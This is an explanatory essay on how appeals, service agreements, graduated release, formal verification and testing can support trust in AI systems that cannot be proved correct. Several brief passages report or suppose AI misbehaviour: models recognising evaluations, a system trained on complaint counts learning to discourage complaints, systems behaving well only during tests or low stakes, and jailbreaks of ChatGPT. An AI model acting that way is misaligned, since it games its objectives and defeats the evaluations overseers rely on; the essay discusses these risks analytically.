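# Trust in AI Systems That Cannot Be Proved Correct: Appeals, Service Guarantees and Graduated Release

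## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Companies and governments use large AI models to answer customers, write software and help decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment. Nobody can prove that such a model will behave correctly on every input, but people still have to decide how much to rely on it. They face much the same problem with doctors, builders and banks, and have long handled it through institutions such as complaints procedures, contracts with penalties, guarantees, insurance and trial periods. Similar arrangements are now being developed for AI. The question is whether these arrangements can sustain trust in a system without a proof that it works, and whether the system and its makers would deserve that trust.

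Suppose a welfare agency buys an AI system to screen benefit claims. The system reads each application and its supporting documents, then either approves the claim for payment or refuses it and gives a reason. Neither the agency nor the company that built the system can prove that its decisions are correct, because there are too many possible applications to check and no one has fully defined a correct decision. But refused claimants can appeal to a human officer, and the company has signed a contract that sets a level of performance and what it owes the agency if it falls short. The agency has also started in a single district and will add others only if the results there are good enough. A claimant in that district and a manager at the agency both have reason to ask whether these safeguards are enough to justify trusting the system.

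### What a proof would give

A correctness guarantee is a proof that a system meets a stated specification on every input in a stated range. The value of such a proof depends on what the specification covers. In *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) examine a retail company's refund department, which has much in common with a benefits office. The department has four rules: only staff with authority over an article may decide claims about it, nobody may decide their own claim, a claim may pass to a different decider at most once, and every claim must end in approval or rejection. Fettke and Reisig had earlier shown how to prove all four. But an employee can still break a rule, or a device can malfunction, while the verified software runs exactly as specified. Fettke and Reisig propose that outsiders compare each claim's record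 with the intended process while the work is under way.

The four rules also don't cover whether the customer was due a refund, and this gap matters more for AI. Similarly, a benefits agency could prove that every claim gets an answer and that no officer reviews her own decisions, and still refuse half the people who qualify.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) said, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." People need trust because guarantees are always incomplete. She added that even elaborate measures against betrayal depend on trust, since somebody has to trust the auditors who check the accounts. An appeal similarly moves part of the claimant's trust from the system to the officer who hears the case.

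### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Trust is a willingness to rely on a system or its provider while exposed to harm if it fails. The provider is the company that builds or sells the system.

Many philosophers would find this definition too wide. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes mere reliance from trust, which means depending on someone's good will. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier also noticed that the two attitudes can mix. A shopper may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. By this standard a claimant can rely on screening software but can trust only the people behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry observes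 that the more we monitor and constrain people, perhaps past some threshold, the less we trust them. An agency that rechecked every decision would have little need to trust its supplier.

The political theorist Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, did without good will. On his account I trust you when I am confident that you value our relationship enough to want it to continue, because you then have a reason of your own to look after my interests. Trust becomes a belief about someone else's incentives. Hardin read reputation in the same way, as a claim about a seller's future interests. To treat it as an estimate of past character, he thought, is almost always a mistake where risky exchanges are involved. His example is John Wanamaker, whose Philadelphia department store offered a full refund with no questions asked at a time when virtually all other sellers left the risk with the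 buyer. (Hardin himself would not have called the customer's attitude trust. With shops, he thought, competence was the whole story.)

Much of the case for covering AI with contracts and warranties follows this reasoning, but it fits the benefits office less well. The company wants the agency's next contract, so it has a reason to look after the agency. The claimant is not the company's customer and cannot take her business elsewhere, so whatever protects her has to come through the agency or the law.

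The wide definition covers both trust and reliance, as Baier used those terms. It suits this subject because most of the evidence comes from people's choices and contract payouts, and it avoids the question of whether software can have good will toward anyone. But it does not distinguish a supplier whose system fails from one who hides the failure, even though they have treated the people who relied on them differently.

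Trustworthiness is the actual reliability, competence and honesty of whatever people trust. It is a property of the system or provider, whereas trust is an attitude of the person relying on it, so people can trust something untrustworthy or distrust something trustworthy. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on audit and accountability, argued that public debate is preoccupied with trust and neglects trustworthiness. Trust helps the people who place it only if they place it well; misplaced trust mostly helps those who set out to deceive others. The aim therefore cannot simply be more trust. The number of people who trust something also does not settle whether they should. O'Neill cited an advertisement that says 50,000 consumers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and replied that they "jolly well can".

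Warranted trust is trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to test for it. An evaluator measures how much people trust a system, changes how good the system is by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measures trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted. If claimants trusted the screening system because its web pages looked professional, their trust would not change when its decisions got worse, so it would be unwarranted even if the system happened to be excellent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) notes that users may also trust an inaccurate system because the empirical evidence they rely on is incomplete.

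Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk, a condition many experiments don't meet. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where its errors don't affect them, does not measure trust.

Acceptance is weaker than any of these. It is willingness to use a system or submit to its decisions, whether or not trust is warranted. In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill pointed out that people who mistrust their tap water can buy bottled water or boil it, so drinking from the tap is some evidence of trust. Where people cannot opt out, what they do is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Benefit claimants cannot opt out, so even if every claimant in a district used a new system, that would not show that any of them trusted it. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public is normally in this position, subject to AI but seldom using it deliberately.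 They also object to valuing trust mainly because it speeds adoption, which makes trustworthiness look secondary to whether companies can persuade or even trick people.

### The model, the provider or the institution

Writers on trust in AI disagree about what people are trusting. Jacovi and colleagues start with the model, and insist that anyone who speaks of trusting it should say what they trust it to do. They use the word "contract" loosely for any behaviour that someone expects of the model. For example, a person might trust the screening system to be right about most claims but not to treat two ethnic groups alike.

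A model is hard to trust, though, because it changes. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) describes trustworthiness as a level that varies over time. In its toy example, a system's only commitment is to be at least 90% accurate. Its trustworthiness is 1 while it meets that commitment, 0.5 if accuracy falls to between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. Once the system is in use, its performance may decline as the world changes and its training data goes out of date. Its designers then retrain it, and the level jumps. Retraining can also alter other properties, such as fairness or how easily people can explain its decisions. A claimant who came to trust the screening system on its record in March may be dealing with a different model in May.

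Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, suggests that trust may depend less on the language model than on the design of the whole system around it: what information it can access, what checks run before it acts, and who can intervene. Knowles and Richards argue that ordinary people often do not know when they are dealing with AI, and could not assess each system if they did. People can instead trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that organisations must follow and the resources for enforcing them. This is different from trusting the companies. Opinion research often assumes that publics who trust their institutions will also be readier to trust AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) calls this assumption the trust-transfer model.

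In the benefits case, the answer depends on who is asking. The claimant deals with the agency and its appeal rules, the agency deals with the provider, and only the provider's engineers deal with the model directly. Appeals and contracts apply mainly to the provider and the surrounding institution, since a model cannot owe anyone a hearing or a refund. So trust in the whole arrangement could be warranted even if the model is mediocre, as long as people reliably catch and repair its mistakes, which is an empirical question.

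### Appeals, service agreements and graduated release

A relational mechanism is an arrangement between a provider and the people affected that creates duties, remedies or a track record. Examples include warranties, insurance and the three arrangements in the benefits office.

An appeal is a request by an affected person to have someone review a decision and change it if it is wrong. Alglave separates contestability, a practically feasible way to challenge a decision, from redress, a practically feasible way to get the error put right. Practical feasibility matters because an appeal that takes nine months is not much use to someone who is behind with the rent. Alglave also asks that the work fall back safely to manual handling when the system is uncertain or fails. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change. It is not an error rate, because people wrongly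 refused may not know the decision was wrong or may give up, and people wrongly paid have no reason to complain.

In a service-level agreement, or SLA, a provider promises a measured level of service and states what it will owe if it misses that level. Ferrario gives examples of measurable commitments, such as 99.9% uptime over any 30-day period, which allows about 43 minutes of outage. Accuracy is harder to check than uptime because somebody has to know the right answers. An accuracy commitment can also allow many errors. A supplier that promised 90% accuracy on 10,000 claims a month could get 1,000 of them wrong and owe nothing. When the supplier does owe something, it pays the agency, and the refused claimant gets nothing unless some other rule provides for her. An SLA is one narrow form of liability, which is the duty to supply an adequate result or pay for the harm caused by an inadequate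 one.

In graduated release, the provider or the agency opens the system to more users, uses or powers in steps, each conditional on the record so far. This limits exposure while the record accumulates, but it limits harm only if the agency is prepared to stop. Jacovi and colleagues regard data from real use as the most representative evidence of how a model behaves in general, but nobody controls which cases turn up, and conditions shift over time. An agency that starts in a district full of retired homeowners, for example, will learn little about claims from students. Retraining between steps also weakens the record, because some of it then describes a model no longer in use.

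### Acceptance, conduct and sorting

People who recommend these mechanisms tend to conflate three claims about their effects. The acceptance claim is that they make people more willing to use a system or abide by its decisions. The conduct claim is that they make the system better or the provider more careful and honest. The sorting claim is that they let outsiders tell good providers from bad ones.

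Any of these can hold without the others. Telling claimants about the right of appeal might make them more content with a refusal even if the officers uphold every decision without reading the file. Acceptance would then rise although nothing had improved. The threat of penalties might make one supplier test its system properly, while every other supplier signs the same terms, including those who expect to pay the penalties and have raised their prices to cover them. A buyer comparing the contracts could not tell which supplier had improved. A generous warranty might instead distinguish a provider whose system was already good, without making the system any better.

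O'Neill's lecture on audit draws nearly the same distinction between conduct and sorting. She asked whether a system of accountability secures more trustworthy performance, and whether it helps individuals to place and refuse trust intelligently. Some systems, she believed, fail at one and some at both. School league tables are simple enough for any parent to read, but a table that counts exam passes above a certain grade treats marks in all subjects as equivalent, and many people doubt that they are. She was also struck that British institutions had strengthened accountability for decades while polls generally showed reported trust falling. This does not prove that accountability fails, and she had her own doubts about the polls, but it is a reason not to assume that better conduct will lead to greater trust. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) is pessimistic about sorting in the AI market,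 arguing that buyers cannot reliably distinguish trustworthy systems from those that "merely perform responsibility".

The claims also need different evidence. To test the acceptance claim, a researcher can offer an appeal to some people and not to others, give both groups something at stake, and compare how willing they are to accept the system. This comparison cannot show whether the system improved. To test the conduct claim, the researcher has to compare error rates, or what providers spend on finding and fixing errors, with and without the mechanism. To test the sorting claim, the researcher needs a market of several providers whose quality the researcher knows independently. The researcher can then check whether the good providers offer stronger terms, and whether buyers who choose by those terms get better systems.

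Sources disagree about whether institutions can establish trust in AI systems at all. Knowles and Richards hold that they can, and that public trust requires them to, because people in complex societies have never judged each expert system for themselves and rely on somebody visibly enforcing the rules. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that accountability keeps human operators in check because they have something to lose, while an AI system has no such stakes and the people and organisations around it bear the consequences of its errors. It concludes that trust has to begin with limits on what the system can do without review.

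## What proof and testing can establish about an AI model

The less engineers can establish about a system before anyone relies on it, the more work is left for institutions. The two main methods are to prove that the system meets a specification and to run it many times and count the failures. Proof works very well for some software but hardly at all for large AI models. Testing works on almost anything, but a clean test record rules out less than people tend to assume.

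### How formal verification works

Engineers use formal verification to produce a correctness guarantee. For a small program that should return the largest number in a list, the engineer first writes a specification in a formal language: the result must be one of the numbers in the list, and no number in the list may be larger. The engineer also needs a model of the system, a mathematical description of what each instruction does when a computer runs it. The engineer then proves that, under this model, the program meets the specification for every possible list, including any that a tester might miss even after trying a million.

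Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, so an unreliable AI model can produce reliable proofs. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, carefully verified checking program will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Anyone relying on the proof does not need to trust the model that wrote it, but does need to trust the checker, the specification and the description of the machine.

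The specification is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose the engineer had required only that the result must not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that requirement, so the checker accepts it, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. In *Verified but Vacuous*, the source of this example, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for simple coding tasks, using a method from earlier research. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the output should be, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separately written specification. A proof without such a tie can still be meaningful, since a programmer can also write a meaningful requirement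 inside the program itself. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program without such a tie, but between 11% and 15% of the programs it accepted still failed hidden tests, depending on the set of tasks.

The description of the machine can also be incomplete. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on a data-compression program that had been proved correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. According to figures quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program itself. The two bugs found were outside what the proofs covered, and one was a buffer overflow in the underlying software that runs all Lean programs. This is an impressive result for the verified code, but an attacker can also use a bug in the software that runs it.

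### Why large models resist proof

The first obstacle is that nobody can write the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens next. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. An easily measured substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until developers train a system to reduce complaints, because the system may learn to discourage people from making them.

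Fairness has the opposite problem, because it has several precise definitions that conflict. Suppose the benefits agency's screening system gives each claimant a score for how likely they are to qualify. The agency might want a score of 70% to mean a 70% chance in every ethnic group. It might also want the average score of people who qualify to be the same in every group, and the average score of people who do not qualify to be the same too. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that no system can satisfy all of these conditions unless the groups qualify at equal rates or the predictions are perfect. The agency cannot use mathematics to decide which property to require, but once it has chosen, an engineer can try to prove that the system has that property. Fettke and Reisig recall that the computer scientist Edsger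 Dijkstra wanted a "firewall" between the "correctness problem", which formal methods can solve, and the "pleasantness problem" of whether a system suits its users. Most of what people want from a language model falls under the pleasantness problem.

Computation is another obstacle. Many neural networks consist of simple units that are either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) still proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 units, by ruling out large groups of combinations at once. But the paper also showed that proving such properties is NP-complete in general. Every known method can therefore take exponentially longer as networks grow, and large language models have millions of units.

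In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, Ammann accepts that a direct proof may not be feasible even for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. She suggests looking instead for a certificate, an object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a quantity that always falls as a system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If engineers can show that this quantity always falls, they know the system will settle down and don't have to trace every path it might take. This approach is promising for power grids, where "stable" has an exact meaning, but it does not help with a system that reads doctors' letters and decides whether someone is too ill to work.

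Even with a specification and unlimited computing power, engineers would have to model the world that the system acts on. A proof about a chatbot's words does not cover their consequences unless it includes a description of how people respond. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much errors in this description weaken a proof. If the description is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% probability that the property holds. The real probability may be much higher.

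### The case for demanding guarantees anyway

Some researchers think these obstacles are a reason to change how people build AI rather than settle for less than proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building systems to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. They distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one that people can be extremely confident will be safe. Their proposal does not depend on anyone understanding the AI, because people could require even an inscrutable system to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

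Dalrymple and colleagues turned this idea into a general design with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check whether a proposed action meets the specification. The AI cannot take an action until the action passes this check. The guarantee might be a limit on the probability of harm rather than absolute, with society choosing the limit as regulators set acceptable risks for nuclear plants. The design also includes monitors that check for signs that the world model is wrong, and a simpler backup system that can take over.

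Advocates of proof base their case partly on the failures of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Advocates also cite bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. A deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory over trial and error, but a bridge has a much simpler job than a chatbot, and engineers can calculate the loads on it.

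A stronger argument, at least for the question of trust, is that this approach forces developers to state their assumptions. Regulators and members of the public can challenge a written specification, which they can't do with a developer's general sense that a model seems safe. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by a US government agency, holds that whoever releases an AI system should have to prove that it performs as claimed. By proof it means evidence such as independent evaluation and certification, which is far weaker than a theorem, and it still considers mandatory certification of every AI system impractical.

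Critics doubted this approach before it had a name. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a proof about a real-world system might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories, and that any provable design would need infeasible amounts of computing power. The point about physics is weak, since current theories are extremely accurate under the conditions in which computers operate. The worry about complexity is more serious, and Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

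These replies help less than they seem to. Including uncertainty keeps the guarantee accurate but may leave it too weak to be useful, as the 37% example shows. The argument from dangerous AI does not cover ordinary harm, since a screening system can wrongly refuse thousands of people without being able to predict anything about their lives. The last reply is correct, but it makes the guarantee conditional, and someone still has to judge the conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, finds that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. The framework's examples also show how much work specification still needs. The proposed specification for a medical diagnosis system is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, which states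 the goal without formally defining it.

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". It later dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems for this work because, as Dalrymple explained in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the plan's £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who took over as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now focuses first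 on cybersecurity.

The technical part of the programme went faster than its founders expected, and the political part went slower. Research on the original idea continues. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), for instance, proposes AI agents that learn a model of their surroundings in a form that engineers can formally analyse. But the programme now works mainly on verifying what AI systems produce, which is much easier than verifying their behaviour in general.

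### Proving the output instead of the model

A proof about a piece of software holds no matter who or what wrote it. The largest demonstration so far is *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which Anthropic published in October with Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

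The 123 libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test enters a library at a particular point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such entry points. For each one, the proof shows that the compiled test program will exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test tries only a sample of those inputs. This is a narrower claim than that the libraries are secure.

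The proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a mathematical description of how Linux behaves. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that they leave out problems caused by multiple threads, code that the program loads while running, and faulty hardware. The proofs do not establish that a library gives right answers or that it has no bugs elsewhere. Claude had to patch some of the libraries before the proofs would go through, and it could not prove other targets at all. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. A week later, Leip (2026) published an end-to-end proof for an x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

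Within these limits, the proofs provide a guarantee that testing could not. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but a small program checks them, so people only have to read the specification and the description of the machine.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes the specification and the choice of assumptions. Another part of Anthropic's project shows how engineers can deal with this by testing the specification. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal specification of how Python behaves. Only testing could check whether that specification was right, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both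 the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs where they differed all involved known edge cases.

The benefits agency could use the same approach for part of its work. Once an officer has established a claimant's income, rent and number of children, the law usually fixes the payment by formula, and a supplier could prove that its software applies the formula correctly. There is no formula for deciding whether a landlord's letter is genuine or whether a bad back prevents someone from working. An AI model could write the verified calculator, but its judgement about the letter would remain unproved.

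Even the calculator's proof needs supporting institutions. Ammann points out that a proof has value only to the extent that other organisations will rely on it. A regulator who receives one from a supplier has to know that it covers the software actually in use, not an earlier version or a different product. The refused claimant is in a weaker position, since she cannot check the proof herself and has to rely on somebody who can.

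### The arithmetic of clean tests

Engineers have to rely on testing for whatever they cannot prove. If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, the probability that it gets through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

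After 10,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system with 10 million uses a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Failures this frequent may not happen, but the test cannot rule them out.

| Clean uses in testing | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
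| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

The rule also helps interpret claims about safety records. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. That is true if "probably" means about 63% confidence, but 95% confidence would require three million miles. A single failure in the record raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

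When aircraft makers began to hand flight controls over to software, the usual target was no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this for a single copy of the software would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could get around the problem. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million uses. But confirming the independence would take just as much testing, and experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same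 difficult inputs. The same doubt applies to using one AI model to check another, especially if the two learned from similar data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe about a program that has run for t hours without a failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only even odds of a thousand more. In the same model, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have given even odds of 999,000 such hours before the test began, so almost all of the confidence comes from what the observer already believed.

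The best-known application is to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would be expected to cause three deaths over that distance, so they would have only a 5% chance of passing. But more frequent events are much easier to measure, and the same fleet could do the equivalent test for reported crashes in about a month.

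If the benefits agency's officers recheck 300 of the system's decisions and find nothing wrong, the error rate is probably below 1%. At 10,000 claims a month, there could still be up to 100 errors a month, which an appeals process could plausibly handle. The agency can therefore use tests of a manageable size to establish whether a system is good enough when people can find and reverse its errors, but not when rare errors would be catastrophic or permanent.

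A developer can run millions of trials of an AI model in a few days, which is an advantage over cars and aircraft, but somebody has to judge the results. If officers cannot review 30 million decisions, the developer will probably use another AI model as the judge. A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 6/n. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the system it is judging, even a perfect record may be very weak evidence that the system is reliable.

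### When later use stops resembling earlier use

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If 10,000 test claims are really variations on 500 typical situations, the relevant limit is nearer 3/500 than 3/10,000. The arithmetic also assumes that later use resembles the test, with the same system receiving the same mix of inputs under the same conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues regard some assumption of this kind as unavoidable in any purely empirical evaluation. In their example, people who get used to self-driving cars start to drive more aggressively around them, so the earlier safety record no longer applies even though the cars have not changed.

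AI models themselves often change too. Strictly speaking, each update sets n back to zero, so an agency that rechecks 300 decisions after every monthly update will never get its limit below 1%. Resetting n is probably too strict for a minor update, which is likely to leave much of the model's behaviour unchanged. But the earlier tests cannot show how much stays the same, so that remains a judgement about the update.

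New users change the mix of inputs. Suppose only 30 of the 300 rechecked claims came from students. The limit is then about 10% for students, compared with 1% for claimants as a whole, and an agency that expands into a university town will depend mostly on the 10% limit. Hostile users are a greater problem because they don't pick their inputs at random. If one phrase in a billion tricks the system into approving a false claim, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it every time and sell it to others.

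Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance.

For these reasons, testing before release is not enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group quoted by NTIA, likewise objected to relying on audits before deployment, because they may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings. At each stage of the release, the agency can keep drawing random samples of real decisions, including ones that nobody appealed, and have officers judge them without seeing the system's answer. It can record the results separately for each version of the model and each group of claimants.

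## The theoretical case for and against relying on institutions

Patients let surgeons operate on them without proof that the operation will succeed, and few could judge the work even if they watched it. They rely on the institutions around the surgeon. Medical schools and licensing bodies select who may practise, colleagues and inspectors watch the results, and hospitals and courts punish carelessness. Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that confidence in a pilot also depends on the system that trains pilots and investigates incidents. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* summarises the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that trust creates room for taking risks, so people can cooperate and make decisions while they are still uncertain.

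O'Neill argues that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete, and this applies to surgeons as much as to software. A benefits agency can also choose its AI supplier, monitor the results and impose penalties. Critics reply that these measures may not affect an AI provider as they affect a surgeon, and may not affect the model at all.

### What a good record can justify

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In medicine, careful testing has often been a better guide than an explanation.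 People could justifiably rely on an AI model that nobody understands in the same way, at least for the specific tasks on which they have tested it.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a philosophical version of this argument known as computational reliabilism. A doctor has good reason to believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, an AI system calculates chemotherapy doses, and the medical staff can trust a dose without knowing how the system arrived at it. Four kinds of evidence show whether it is reliable:

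- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

Many people would rather see how the system reaches its answers. Engineers can build a second program that appears to show why the first one classified a mole as cancerous, for instance by its size and colour. Durán and Jongsma reply that a doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque as the first. They accept transparency as further evidence, but not as a solution. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later statement of the theory, also places justification outside the algorithm, in methods, metrics, expert competence and research cultures.

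If this is right, a track record and outside scrutiny can partly substitute for a proof. But the theory's formal statement is weak, because it is only that the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those from an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. That is hard to dispute, but a hospital cannot use it to determine how reliable a dosing system needs to be. Also, a drug stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy, whereas a provider may update its model every month.

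*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) points out that generative models inevitably make things up, and that nobody can trace these errors to a particular defect in the computation. It argues that reliability indicators will remain inadequate for rigorous science unless they describe the nature and source of errors. Suppose two dosing systems are each wrong 2% of the time, but one makes scattered errors and the other invents a kidney result whenever the patient's file lacks one. The overall error rate would not reveal the second pattern, which a doctor could guard against if they knew about it.

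Some indicators also deserve more weight than others. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes among its indicators how clinicians, nurses and the public come to endorse or dismiss a system. Endorsement from clinicians who have compared the system's output with their patients' outcomes is evidence, but the public's may be no better than that of the 50,000 biscuit eaters in O'Neill's advertisement.

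Even a well-founded belief does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups accept the output and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found parts of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still saw reasons for fear. A good record might justify the benefits agency in believing that a claimant probably does not qualify, but the agency still has to decide how probable that must be before it refuses her, and to answer for the decision.

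### Preparing for failure

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, make a similar case at the level of public policy. They argue that approaches that depend on knowing the risks in advance suit AI poorly, because those risks are hard to establish before people use a system. They think liability does better, although it is often unclear what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful technology. They prefer resilience, which means preparing for failures so that they do less damage. Examples include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and software that defaults to a safe state when it malfunctions.

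Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to filter out bad systems gradually, by requiring a system to perform reliably in less critical settings before letting it make consequential decisions. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. This argument is persuasive for clumsy failures, but less so for a system that behaves well only while the stakes are low or while it recognises a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that better AI also helps people to detect it.

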